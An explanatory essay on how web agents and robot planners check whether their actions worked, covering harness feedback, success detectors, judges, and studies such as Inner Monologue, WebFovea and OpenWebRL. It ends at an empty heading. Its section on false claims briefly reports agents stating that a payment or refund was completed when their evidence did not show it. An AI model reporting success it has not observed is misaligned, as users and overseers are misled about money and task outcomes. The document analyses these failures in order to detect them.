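# Checking a Web Agent's Steps with Feedback from the Page

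## What a web agent can check after each step

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites by choosing one browser action at a time, such as clicking, typing text or opening a new address. People use web agents to fill in forms, gather prices and buy things. Because the agent works on pages that other people built and cannot inspect the systems behind them, it cannot be sure that an action did what it intended. Most of the evidence has to come from environment feedback, which is anything the site, the browser or a simulation of them returns after an action, such as a new page, a message, an error or a status code.

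For example, a user might ask an agent to buy Ruth Hall one ticket for a morning train from London to York on Friday 18 December. The agent has to set the date, choose a train, enter the passenger's details and pay. The search form opens with today's date already in it.

### The loop

Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build web agents, describes the agent's loop in four steps. The application sends the model the task and a screenshot. The model proposes an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. The application performs that action in the browser, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. This repeats until the task ends.

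The harness is the code that connects the model to the browser. The model has no direct access to the page, so its only information about the result of its last click is what the harness returns. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) divides the harness's work into interpreting the model's reply as an action, executing it, reporting the result and showing the next view. In some harnesses, the report also describes what changed on the page.

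A step is one action together with the observations before and after it, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. Real systems don't always separate steps this clearly. Claude models operate a browser through Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, and they can return several actions in one turn, such as clicking a search box, typing text and pressing Enter. The harness runs the actions in order and stops at the first one that fails. For most actions it can return just a short acknowledgment, such as "Clicked element ref_3", so the model may not see the page again until the end of the batch. An agent that types the date and presses Search in one batch therefore searches before it can check whether the calendar accepted the date. The acknowledgment shows only that the harness delivered the click.

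### What the agent can observe

A screenshot shows what a person would see in the visible part of the page, such as a greyed-out button or a red warning beside a field. It doesn't show anything further down the page.

The Document Object Model, or DOM, is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code. It is long and holds every heading, box and button, along with much that never appears on screen. The accessibility tree is a shorter version. In *WebArena*, a benchmark built from self-hosted websites, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe it as the subset of the DOM that matters for displaying the page, with each element given as a role (link, button), its text and its properties. For the ticket form, it might contain a text box with the label "Outward" and the value "18/12/2026", which a program can compare directly with the instruction. Anthropic warns that some content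 has no useful entry in the tree, such as interfaces that a script paints onto a canvas. For that content, the agent has to use screenshots.

The remaining source is network traffic. When the agent presses Search, the browser sends a request to the site's server, which returns a status code (200 for success, 500 for an internal error) and usually some content. Anthropic's tool can list the method, address, status, type and timing of each request. The listing is off by default, partly because not every browser setup can supply it and partly because it adds more page-controlled text to what the model reads. The research harness in *Back to Basics* (2026) stores far more, including the body of every request, the response, and the server's request log. It can do this because all its sites run on one local server, whereas a customer's agent at a real ticket shop has no access to the server's log.

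The saved state is the shop server's record of whether a booking exists, for which day, and whether the payment went through. The agent does not see it. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the standard notation, in which the environment is in some state *s* and the agent receives only an observation *o* = Ω(*s*), where Ω determines how much of the state shows. Two different states can give the same observation. Suppose the shop displays a green tick as soon as the user presses Pay. The screen then looks the same whether the booking was recorded or lost, so the agent cannot tell which happened by reading it. The agent has to take another step, such as opening the list of bookings in the user's account, to reach a page on which the two cases differ, though a page can still disagree with the server's record.

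Benchmarks avoid the problem by hosting the sites on their own servers. The scoring programs of Zhou and colleagues can check the sites' databases to see whether the agent actually placed an order. This works for grading agents in a laboratory, but a shop's customer has no access to the shop's database.

### Conditions before and after an action

A precondition is something that must be true before an action, and a postcondition is something that should be true after it. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds both to the procedures that its web agents reuse, and checks them with fixed rules on addresses, page elements, text and form values. The right evidence depends on the action. After typing, the check compares the field's value with the intended text; after a click, it looks for a changed state or a new page; after a menu choice, it checks the chosen option. The error codes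 separate an action attempted in the wrong state from one that completed without its expected effect, which is useful because the two need different repairs.

For the ticket, the checks might look like this:

| Step | What to check | Evidence | Cost of a wrong "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the date | The form holds 18 December | Value of the date field; date above the search results | All later steps concern the wrong day |
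| Choose a train | Direction, departure time and fare type fit the request | Selected row; order summary | Wrong train, or a fare with stricter conditions |
| Enter the passenger | Name and any railcard are right; no field shows an error | Field values; arrival at the payment page | A ticket in the wrong name, or a discount the passenger has no card for |
| Pay | Before: the whole order fits the request. After: exactly one booking exists | Order summary; then booking reference, account page, confirmation e-mail | Money spent on the wrong ticket or on none, or a second ticket if the agent pays again |

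Mistakes are easier to fix when the agent checks each field right after filling it in. Suppose an agent booking a train types "18/12/2026" and a script on the page discards the entry and restores today's date. If the agent reads the field back immediately, it can correct the date with one more action. If it doesn't notice until the order summary, it has to search again and choose another train, which is tedious but doesn't cost any money.

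After payment, the railway's rules limit how a booking mistake can be fixed. Long-distance tickets in Britain are often Advance tickets. *Know your rail rights*, a guide from the rail regulator ORR, describes these as valid only on the date and train shown. A passenger who picked the wrong day gets no refund, but can change the date or time before the first reserved train leaves, possibly for a fee. Grand Central, which runs trains between London and York, charges £10 per person for each single ticket and each change, plus any difference in fare, according to its *Advance Tickets Terms and Conditions*. If the new train is cheaper, the passenger gets nothing back. Once the reserved train has left, the ticket has no value, so if it was booked for today by mistake and nobody notices before departure, the whole fare is lost.

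A flexible ticket may not help. According to ORR, passengers can ask for a refund on Anytime and Off-Peak tickets bought since 1 April 2026 until 23:59 on the day before the ticket becomes valid. After that, they can ask only in exceptional circumstances or when the service fails. If someone mistakenly buys a ticket for the same day, the deadline has already passed.

Paying is a consequential action, one whose effects on money, records or other people are hard or impossible to undo. Gu and colleagues give submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings as examples from a single shopping site. The preconditions of such an action include more than the fields the agent filled in. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) points out that an action can be valid for the task and still have a consequence the user never authorized, because of options the page had already selected.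 If the ticket shop ticks travel insurance by default, an agent that checks only the date, train and name before pressing Pay will also buy the insurance.

### Success detectors and judges

A success detector is a program or model that outputs yes or no depending on whether an action or task achieved its aim. It can be as simple as a line of code that compares the date field with "18/12/2026", which is probably the best detector available for checking that date.

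Other conditions are hard to check with such rules. For example, it is hard to write a rule in advance that recognizes a confirmation page on every shop, so developers use a language model, called a judge, to decide from screenshots, page text or action logs. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the judge's prompt contains the intended step, the history of actions and a simplified text of the current page, and the judge must decide whether the step had its expected effects.

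A judge can also work from a page description, a text account of what the page shows or what changed on it. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The first describes how the view changed after an action, without seeing the task or the purpose of the action. The second compares the descriptions with the task. Suh and colleagues keep the models separate because a model that knows the agent was trying to save a file may assume that the save worked, whatever the screen shows. In the ticket task, the first model would write that the calendar closed and the field shows 5 December, and the second would find that the user wanted the 18th.

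The checker in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) can answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", because a change may take time to become visible. Ten seconds after payment, an empty booking list could mean failure or delay. A checker limited to "yes" or "no" might answer "no", and the agent might then pay again. The paper also requires that a check only read and never change anything, so the agent can check by reloading the booking list but not by pressing Pay again.

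### False reports and false claims

A false success report is feedback from the environment that an action worked when it actually failed or did something else. For example, a ticket shop may show "Booking confirmed" when the server never stored the booking. The error is in the environment, so even an agent that reads the page accurately will repeat it.

An agent makes a false completion claim when it says a task is done and it is not. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicks Pay and then waits, although the tool's reply suggested taking a new snapshot of the page. The agent then reports a dialog with the words "Payment has been completed". Nothing it had observed supports that, and the next snapshot still shows the payment form with its Pay button. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this kind of mismatch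 "false success", as when an airline agent assures a customer of a refund that the database does not contain, and contrasts it with honest failure, in which the agent admits that it could not finish.

The two errors need different remedies. Looking at the page again would have corrected the agent that imagined a dialog, but it doesn't help when the confirmation page itself is wrong. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between attested evidence, such as a screenshot taken after the action or a database query, and asserted evidence, such as the agent's own closing message. Asserted evidence can help decide where to look next but cannot establish success by itself. This rule is enough to catch the imagined dialog. It doesn't catch the false confirmation page, which really did appear, unless the check also requires evidence of a stored booking.

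Checks can also be wrong. A false positive occurs when a check approves a step or task that failed, and a false negative occurs when it rejects one that succeeded. The false positive rate is the share of failures that the check approves, which is easy to confuse with the share of approvals that are wrong. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 bookings and 100 fail. If a check approves all 900 successful bookings and 20 of the failed ones, its false positive rate is 20% (20 of 100), but only about 2% of its approvals are wrong (20 of 920).

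Which error is worse depends on the step. Suh and colleagues argue that in routine automation a needless stop is worse than a missed error, as long as separate safeguards cover irreversible actions. That seems right for the date field, since a later check may still catch the mistake. At the Pay button, a false positive can cost the user the fare, while a false negative only means the user has to answer one question. Once the payment has gone through, a false negative is also dangerous, because it can lead the agent to buy a second ticket.

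### Before the action, just after it, and at the end

A check before the action tests its preconditions and can stop it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking at this point by distinguishing clean failures, where the action does not take effect and the agent can try again, from silent ones, where it takes effect but does the wrong thing. A later check may miss a silent failure, and it cannot prevent one even if it finds it. A person can also check the action before it runs. Google has a safety system mark each proposed action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide to the company's tool for operating whole desktops, advises developers who ask for confirmation to do so before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a purchase. No check before the action can establish whether the server will then carry out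 the request.

A check just after an action tests its postconditions. Anthropic notes that its model sometimes assumes outcomes without checking them, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result before going on. Suh and colleagues consider most such checks redundant. They argue that the next action's precondition presupposes the last action's effect, so a check before the next action will catch the failure one step late. This holds only if the precondition is complete enough. For example, "a nine o'clock train is on the list" can pass on the wrong date, because there is a nine o'clock train on most days. They do keep a check after the last action, which is the payment in the ticket task, because no next action follows to expose its failure.

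A check at the end of the task compares the whole result with what the user asked for. It can use the trajectory, the current screen and, if accessible, the saved state. For the ticket, this means opening the account's booking list and checking the date, train, name and number of tickets. The payment has already been made by then, but finding a mistake quickly can still help. An Advance ticket for a later train can still be changed, and the retailer described in Railsmartr's *changes to ticket refund rules* will consider an exception for flexible tickets if the customer identifies a booking mistake within 15 minutes of purchase.

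## Inner Monologue: success detectors in a robot planner

Robotics researchers at Google were among the first to tell a language model whether its last action had worked. By 2022 they already had a system, SayCan, in which a language model chose a kitchen robot's next action from a fixed set of trained skills, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer. SayCan scored each skill by multiplying the language model's probability for it by an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out from its current position. It then continued the plan as if the chosen skill had succeeded, even if the can had slipped out of the gripper.

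After the robot carried out each skill, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added text about the result to the planner's prompt. The name refers to how people talk themselves through a task, for example by noting that a key doesn't fit and trying another. The language model needed no extra training. Its prompt contained a few examples in which a robot fails, receives a note about the failure and tries again, and the model continued the pattern.

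### Three kinds of feedback

Success detection gives a yes or no on whether the last skill worked. In the kitchen version, the software added a note to the prompt only when the answer was no. If the detector missed a failure, the planner therefore got the same prompt as it would have after a success.

Passive scene description is text that the planner receives at every step without asking, such as a list of the objects in view or the goals the robot has met so far. Active scene description is an answer to a question the planner chose to ask. In one of the prompt's examples, the robot asks a person whether it picked up a chocolate bar that may be too thin for its gripper. In another, it asks which drink the user would like. People answered all such questions in the study, although a model that answers questions about images could answer them too.

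All three kinds of feedback have counterparts on a ticket site. A success detector could check that the date field accepted 18 December. An accessibility tree sent after every action is a passive description. Opening the account's booking list to look for the ticket is close to an active description.

### The simulated tabletop

The study's most detailed comparison used a simulated robot arm and a table with up to four coloured blocks and three bowls. The arm had 15 steps to carry out an instruction, such as to put each block in the bowl of the same colour. Huang and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task. They added random noise to the camera image, the arm's choice of where to pick and place, and the position where the block landed, so that skills often failed.

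Scripts with access to the simulator's exact positions supplied the feedback, which is like checking a booking in the shop's own database. A placement counted as successful if the block ended up less than 4 cm from the centre of its target and higher than the target.

One version of the planner received only the list of objects at the start. Another also received a yes or no after each skill, indicating whether it had succeeded. In the last version, the planner first wrote down the goals implied by the instruction, and after each skill a script listed all the goals that were currently met.

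| Task | Object list only | With success detection | With list of goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Stack all blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Stack all blocks at a given corner or side | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| All blocks to one corner or side | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
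| Blocks in different corners | 20% | 20% | 26% |

On matching bowls, success detection added seven successful episodes out of 50, and the list of goals added another six. Two identical systems could easily differ by five episodes by chance, so the first gain is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing because success detection helped just as much on mismatched bowls and also helped on pick and place.

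The last three tasks in the table show no benefit from success detection. The drops of one and three episodes are too small to suggest that it did harm. The lack of benefit may be partly because the detector reports only whether the latest skill succeeded, while the arm can knock over something it placed earlier. One of the prompt's examples has this problem. The robot moves three blocks to a corner, the first block then disappears from the list of goals met, and the robot moves it again. With success detection alone, the planner would have received three successes and stopped with one block out of place.

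That cannot be the whole explanation, because the list of goals hardly helped on those three tasks either. Huang and colleagues also tested CLIPort, a robot policy trained on whole tasks without a language-model planner. When a perfect signal stopped it as soon as the task was complete, it got all the blocks into one bowl in 94% of episodes. The task was therefore possible despite the noise, so the planner or its pick-and-place skill was probably the limit. The same policy succeeded in only 32% of episodes when it ran for a fixed number of steps, which suggests how much a reliable check at the end of a task can help.

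The goal list's advantage may also come partly from having the planner write out its reasoning. In that version, before choosing its next action, the planner wrote a short line about what remained to be done.

Web forms can undo earlier work too. Suppose an agent sets the date to 18 December and then changes the number of passengers, and the form reloads with today's date. A check on the passenger field passes, so the agent finds the mistake only if it also rechecks the fields it set earlier.

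Huang and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on a real table, with ten runs of each of two tasks. The planner succeeded in 45% of runs with only an updated object list, 40% with only success detection and 90% with both. It left out objects hidden at the start when it lacked the updated list, and did not retry failed placements when it lacked success detection. The detector compared a block's measured position with its target and allowed an error of 3 cm, a large margin for a 4 cm block. The researchers chose this limit because the measured centre was often wrong, and a stricter limit would have rejected good placements.

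### The kitchen

The kitchen experiment compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue on a mobile robot. The instructions included picking up a snack, throwing away a drink and putting a can in a drawer. In some of the 120 runs, people interfered while the robot was carrying out a skill, to make it fail. The success rates in those runs were:

| Task with disturbance | SayCan | Success detection | Success detection and object list |
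|---|---|---|---|
| Picking things up | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving around and handling objects | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

SayCan had no procedure for retrying, so it almost never recovered. Across all runs, with and without disturbance, it completed 30.8% of tasks, compared with 48.7% for success detection and 60.4% for success detection with an object list. The overall differences are more reliable than the individual cells, which come from about seven runs each.

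The 60.4% result also depended on people typing in the object lists by hand. When Huang and colleagues tried two automatic object recognizers on ten kitchen episodes, one missed 28% of the objects, and most of the objects the other reported were not there. The version with success detection alone used a trained detector and no human help, so its 48.7% is a better guide to what the system could do by itself.

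Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, reviewed 105 papers on language in robots and similar agents. Despite the limits of its experiment, *Inner Monologue* was one of only 30 that reported a case where an observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later action. They add that a learned success detector supports a claim about behaviour only as far as someone has validated it in the setting where it is used. Huang and colleagues give no false positive or false negative rate for their kitchen detector.

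### When the detector is wrong

The kitchen detector combined two models, both built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The first received the name of the skill and the camera images from before and after it, and estimated the probability that the skill had worked. The second received only the images and picked the skill that best explained the change. The detector reported success only if the first model's probability was high enough and the second model picked the skill the robot had attempted. Suh and colleagues also keep their two models separate.

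Huang and colleagues added the second model to reduce false positives. Suppose each model approves 20% of failed skills and 95% of successful ones. If their errors were independent, both models would approve only 4% of the failures, but also only about 90% of the successes. Their errors probably overlap, since both models look at the same two images, so the reduction in false positives would be smaller.

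This trade makes sense because the two errors have different consequences. After a false negative, the robot retries a skill that had already worked, which usually takes a little time. A false positive leads the planner to continue with incorrect information about the kitchen. The planner receives information about the room only as text, so if the detector wrongly reports that the robot is holding a can, the planner may send the robot across the room with an empty gripper. Huang and colleagues describe this as making part of the environment unobservable to the planner.

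*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) later compared the effects of false positives and false negatives directly, in robots where a model issues commands and a success detector decides when each command is finished. The researchers corrupted the detector's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, neither kind of error reduced performance. At higher rates, false positives reduced it drastically and false negatives only moderately. False positives probably do more harm because a false "completed" makes the model issue the next command too early.

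Inner Monologue notes that its result for false negatives may be too favourable. The artificial errors were independent, so a detector that wrongly answered no would probably answer yes a moment later. Real errors tend to persist. For example, a detector that cannot see a can behind the gripper will keep missing it, and one that does not recognize a shop's confirmation page may reject it after every reload.

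Needless retries can also spoil a task that was going well. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) added a vision-language model to a real robot as a checker that could trigger up to three retries. Without it, the robot completed 34 of 60 normal runs and 9 of 60 disturbed runs, in which people moved or swapped objects. An off-the-shelf checker raised successes to 25 in the disturbed runs but cut them to 28 in the normal runs. After training on examples of robot failures, the checker raised successes to 38 in the disturbed runs and 44 in the normal runs. An inaccurate checker can therefore help where actions often fail but do harm where they usually work.

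Detecting success is still difficult for robots. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) lists hidden objects, poor lighting, ambiguous instructions and the need to combine several camera views among the causes. Google's next model judges success from live video. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it places a video frame in the correct one of five bands of task progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

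Even a perfect detector helps only if the planner acts on its reports. In some runs of *Inner Monologue*, the planner ignored the feedback and proposed skills involving objects that were not in the scene. Han saw a similar failure in a web agent that kept repeating an action despite notes that nothing had changed.

### From the kitchen to the website

Within months, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to online shopping in *ReAct*. They credit *Inner Monologue* as the first closed-loop system of this kind that they know of. They let the language model write free-form reasoning between its actions and tested it on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. The model bought an item that met every requirement in 40% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% when it acted without written reasoning. The purchases were not real, so the test could not measure the cost of a mistaken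 order.

Yao and colleagues also tested prompts in the style of *Inner Monologue*, in which the model's notes covered only its surroundings and what remained to be done. In a text game about household tasks, the best of these prompts had a 53% success rate, compared with 71% for the best *ReAct* prompt. With the restricted notes, the model often misjudged whether it had finished part of the task. More frequent feedback is of limited use if the agent cannot relate it to a plan.

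Web agents can take the robot's three responses to failure, but each needs some adjustment:

- **Retry.** Picking up a can again is usually harmless, and so is typing a date again. Pressing Pay again is not, so the agent first needs to find out whether the payment went through.
- **Replan.** A bare "no" does not tell the planner whether to repeat a skill or change the plan. In one *Inner Monologue* example, the robot failed to lift a purple block. A person explained that the block was too heavy, and the planner then proposed finding a lighter one. On a ticket site, "this fare has sold out" is similarly more useful than "the click failed".
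- **Ask.** A question can settle what the agent cannot see, but some agents ask too much. *ReSpAct* (2024) compares an agent that talks to its user when needed with an *Inner Monologue*-style version. The second kept repeating questions and failed to notice when it was done, and it completed 48.5% of tasks instead of 87.3%.

The detector itself is harder to transfer to a web agent. Huang and colleagues chose what evidence their detectors would use, and they took it from the objects themselves, through a camera or the simulator's exact positions. A camera image of a can in the gripper can be blurred or misread, but it shows the can directly. The words "Booking confirmed" are only a message from the shop's software. A second model that reads the same page, like the second half of the kitchen detector, would repeat any error in that message.

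## WebFovea: telling the agent what changed on the page

A harness can catch some failed clicks without a trained detector by recording a few facts about the page before and after the action and comparing the two sets. If the two sets match, the click probably did nothing, and the harness can tell the model so in one sentence. Han built this comparison into WebFovea, a web agent that came second in a 2026 contest on live websites, and reported where the comparison went wrong and where it made no difference.

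At each step, the model in WebFovea receives the task, the text of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and sometimes a one-sentence note about its last action. It never receives the DOM or the accessibility tree, but the harness reads the DOM and can detect things that a screenshot doesn't show.

### Comparing the page before and after

The harness reduces the page to a fingerprint of six facts: the address, the title, the number of elements, the length of the text, the scroll position and the focus, meaning the element that would receive anything typed. A click then goes through these stages:

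1. The model proposes a click at a point in the screenshot.
2. The harness takes a fingerprint of the page.
3. It performs the click. If a new page opens, it waits between one and eight seconds for the page to settle.
4. It takes a second fingerprint and compares it with the first.
5. If nothing has changed, it adds a note to the model's next prompt. The note names the element at the click point and indicates whether that element is clickable.

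Suppose the agent tries to click the Search button on the ticket form but clicks the empty space beside it. The next screenshot looks the same as the last one, which could also happen if the site were slow. The agent can tell that it missed the button if it receives a note that the click landed on an unclickable part of the background.

The fingerprint is coarse enough to ignore most changes from things like ticking clocks and rotating banners. When a clock moves from 10:41 to 10:42, for example, the text stays the same length. Comparing screenshots pixel by pixel would be simpler, but it would count these as changes after every click.

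A coarse fingerprint also misses real changes. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) analysed Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites in which annotators recorded the correct actions. In 52.9% of the steps that stayed on the same page, the action neither added nor removed elements. A harness that checked only the element count would report these correct actions as failures.

Typing is especially hard to check. If the cursor is already in the date field, typing a date may change none of the six facts, because the value of a text box is usually not part of the page's text. WebFovea therefore has a separate action for filling in a box. It moves the focus to the box, clears it, types the text and then reads back the value the box now holds, so the model finds out at once if the ticket form has restored today's date.

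The same action fixes a problem with focus. When clicking on a box and typing were separate actions, a slightly misplaced click sent the text to another element or nowhere. In 15 of the 70 development tasks, the model entered the same input more than once. Han tested the new action on ten tasks, together with a repair to the Enter key. The agent solved four of them instead of two and took 12% fewer steps, so the change seems to have helped. However, the number of repeated inputs, which Han had chosen in advance as the measure of success, stayed at six.

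WebFovea handles drop-down menus similarly. The browser draws the list of options outside the page, so the list never appears in the screenshot, and in one task the model clicked the same menu nine times before giving up. In the later version, the model names an option and the harness selects it directly. If that fails, the harness returns the available options.

### Three wrong reports and their repairs

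The first two errors came from frames. A frame is a page embedded in another page, often to show a chart or a document. The browser keeps a separate tree of elements for it.

WebFovea originally took a fingerprint of the outer page only. When a click inside a frame worked, the frame changed but the outer page stayed the same, so the harness reported "no detectable change". Because of this report, the model abandoned an action that had succeeded. Han fixed this by also taking a fingerprint of the frame where the click lands.

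With that repair alone, Han would have replaced a false negative with a false positive. A click anywhere inside a frame moves the outer page's focus to the frame, even if the click hits nothing. Because focus is part of the fingerprint, the comparison would have found a change after every such click and made them all look successful. The harness now ignores focus moving into a frame.

The third error concerned tooltips, the small labels that appear when the pointer rests on part of a chart. When the pointer moves from one bar to the next, the tooltip might change from "6.4" to "7.1". Because both labels are the same length, the harness reported no change. For hovering and for actions on graphics, WebFovea now also compares a hash of the page's text, a short code that changes with almost any edit. Using the hash for every action would bring back the problem with clocks. The hash also can't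 detect a change in a picture or in a chart that a script paints onto a canvas, since neither is text. Han suggests comparing the images themselves in future.

WebFovea's harness can use a correct report of "no change" even if the model never reads it. Some embedded charts don't respond to the browser's ordinary mouse clicks. In one test, three ordinary clicks on a frame had no effect, but a click sent directly to the element through the DOM worked. When a click lands in a frame and neither fingerprint changes, the harness now repeats the click through the DOM. This let the agent select Bolivia on a Fragile States Index dashboard and read a score, in a task that no earlier version had solved.

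The automatic repeat is safe on a chart but would be risky at a checkout. Shops often place the card form in a frame supplied by a payment company. If the first click submitted the payment and the frame was slow to respond, the harness would detect no change and might submit the payment again. WebFovea only looked up information, so this risk did not arise.

### Accurate notes that the model did not act on

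Han tested the notes on ten tasks in which the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. The agent solved none of the tasks with or without the notes, and used a total of 400 steps in each condition. The model acknowledged the notes in its written thoughts but still repeated the action.

Notes may not have been able to help with some of these tasks. In early versions of the agent, every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges, because the model received a smaller image than the harness assumed. A note could show the model that its click did nothing, but any other click it tried would miss too. The model could still have stopped or tried the keyboard, and either would have been better than using up every remaining step.

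Han next tried ending a task after six steps without a change. This rescued no tasks and cut short one that would have succeeded, so Han removed the rule. A similar rule in the code that the contest organizers supplied ended a task after ten scrolls in a row, which stopped an agent reading a long table. WebFovea applies the scroll rule only if the page has also stopped changing, and two of three test tasks recovered with this version.

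The final version limits particular actions instead. The harness allows two reloads, 15 returns to the previous page and ten searches for text on the page per task. It rejects further attempts and explains why. Each task may take at most 80 steps and 30 minutes. According to Han, such limits stopped repeated actions where instructions in the prompt had failed, but the evidence is limited. In the closest comparison, a version that both blocked browser shortcuts and added the notes solved two of ten tasks, up from none. That version could still open any address directly, which Han later prevented. The final version has no separate limit on ordinary clicks, so an agent can keep clicking a button that does nothing until it reaches the step or time limit.

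*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) found the same gap between warning and behaviour in smaller models that operate a desktop computer. After a written warning that it was in a loop, one model repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of the recovery attempts failed. Yet the model could often produce a different action. When Lee and Choi asked it for four actions from the same point in a loop, all four differed in 47.7% of cases and were identical in only 8.4%.

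Their harness uses this. When it detects a loop, it requests four candidate actions, discards any that would continue the loop, and has the model choose from the rest. One of the models they tested received only this control. Its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with a 50-step limit, and by about as much with a 100-step limit. Breaking a loop gives the agent another chance, but the agent may still not know how to do the task.

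The benefit also depends on the model. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, another team (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) built a desktop agent with a stricter response to loops. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent must act in another way, for example through a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, it must change its whole approach. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 steps, removing this mechanism lowered the success rate from 63.1% to 58.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 100 steps, removing it made almost no difference, because that model got into loops about half as often.

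### The rise from 31 to 57

The contest used tasks of the kind that Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, call end-to-end retrieval. The agent starts on a live website, finds a piece of information by using the site's own controls and returns one answer. Reaching the right page is not enough. The organizers ran each submission on 100 hidden tasks, and Han submitted four versions within five days:

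| Date (2026) | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31 | Corrected click positions; menus; hovering; no direct access to addresses |
| 31 August | 41 | Text search on the page; a back action; better distribution of tasks among browsers |
| 1 September | 46 | Filling in boxes with read-back; removal of stray symbols from the model's output |
| 2 September | 57 | Repeated clicks inside frames; limit raised to 80 steps; retries after failed model calls |

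All four versions used Claude Opus 4.6, so the improvement came from the harness, apart from chance variation between runs. Every submission combined several changes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better feedback. Much of the first gain was unrelated to feedback. The first version ran out of time after 79 tasks, while the second finished 97, and Han estimates that the extra tasks account for about seven of the ten points.

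It is just as hard to tell how much each change contributed to the last submission's score. The repeated clicks inside frames depend on the repaired fingerprint, but Han tested them on only one task. Raising the step limit from 40 to 80 increased the number of solved tasks in a set of eight from at most one to four, and may well have contributed more to the score.

The strongest evidence in Han's tests is about clicking. A version with corrected click positions solved 20 of 24 development tasks, compared with eight before, though it also included other changes. The correction was already in the submission that scored 31, so it doesn't explain any of the later rise.

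Each score also comes from a single run on websites that change from day to day. With 100 tasks and a score near 50, the standard error is about five points, so the step from 41 to 46 could be chance, but the rise from 31 to 57 is too large to be chance. Han tested individual components on one to 24 tasks with only one model, and presents those results as directional evidence rather than proof.

### OpenWebRL: a message after every action

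WebFovea's harness sends a note about a click only when it finds no change. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns a short text after every action. It trains a small model (about four billion parameters) by letting it attempt tasks on live websites and rewarding it when a judge decides that it succeeded. As with Anthropic's browser tool, the model may request several actions in one turn, and the harness reports on each one separately.

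Before each action, the harness records the page's address, the number of open tabs, the scroll position, the focused element and, for a click, the element at that point. Afterwards it applies a rule that depends on the action:

| Action | What the harness checks | What the message adds |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Element at the click point, address, number of tabs | The element's name, and either the new page or a note that no page or tab opened |
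| Type | Focused box and its value after typing | The value in the box, if it differs from the typed text |
| Scroll | Scroll position before and after | A note if the position did not change, since the page may be at its end |
| Press keys | Address before and after | The keys pressed and any new page |
| Open an address | Errors from the browser | The error, if the page did not load |

The messages begin with "Succeed" or "Failed", where "Succeed" means only that the browser carried out the action without an error. One published example reports success for a click on a plain block of the page, then notes that no navigation or new tab followed. By these rules, a click that opens the calendar on a ticket form would get much the same message as one that does nothing. Neither changes the address or the number of tabs, so the model has to tell them apart from the screenshot.

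The rule for typing is more informative because it compares the result with what the agent intended. In another example, the message reports that the field holds "New York, NY", which is not what the agent typed. The site had presumably replaced the entry with its own suggestion.

Yang and colleagues, unlike Han, measured the effect of the text messages separately. They trained one model with the messages and another without them, from the same starting point and with at most 15 steps per attempt. Without the messages, the success rate fell on three sets of tasks on live websites, from 70.1% to 64.9% on WebVoyager, from 65.0% to 57.0% on Online-Mind2Web and from 63.3% to 56.7% on DeepShop. The DeepShop drop is only ten tasks out of 150, but because the rate fell on all three sets, chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

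The experiment may still overstate how much such messages would help another agent. The shared starting model had already learned from examples that contained them, so removing them also made its input less like its training data. The judge that decided the rewards read the messages too, and its decisions may have become less accurate without them. The agent's prompt also keeps the text messages from all earlier steps but only the latest screenshot, so removing the messages takes away its main record of whether earlier actions worked. WebFovea's model has five screenshots, which give it more evidence of what happened when the text is missing.

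These differences help explain why feedback appears to work in one study and fail in the other. Han gave notes to a finished model and tested them on ten tasks chosen because the agent was stuck. Yang and colleagues tested ordinary tasks, and their model had thousands of attempts to learn how to respond to each kind of message. A model may need that practice before a report of failure changes its next action. Neither study tests this directly, for example by comparing a model trained on the messages with one that wasn't, using the same messages and tasks.

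Feedback also mattered less than the model's own earlier reasoning. When Yang and colleagues removed that reasoning from the prompt, success on Online-Mind2Web fell by 23.7 points, about three times as much as when they removed the feedback messages. As in *ReAct*, the agent seems to need a record of its plan to use what it learns about each action.

### When the wrong thing changes

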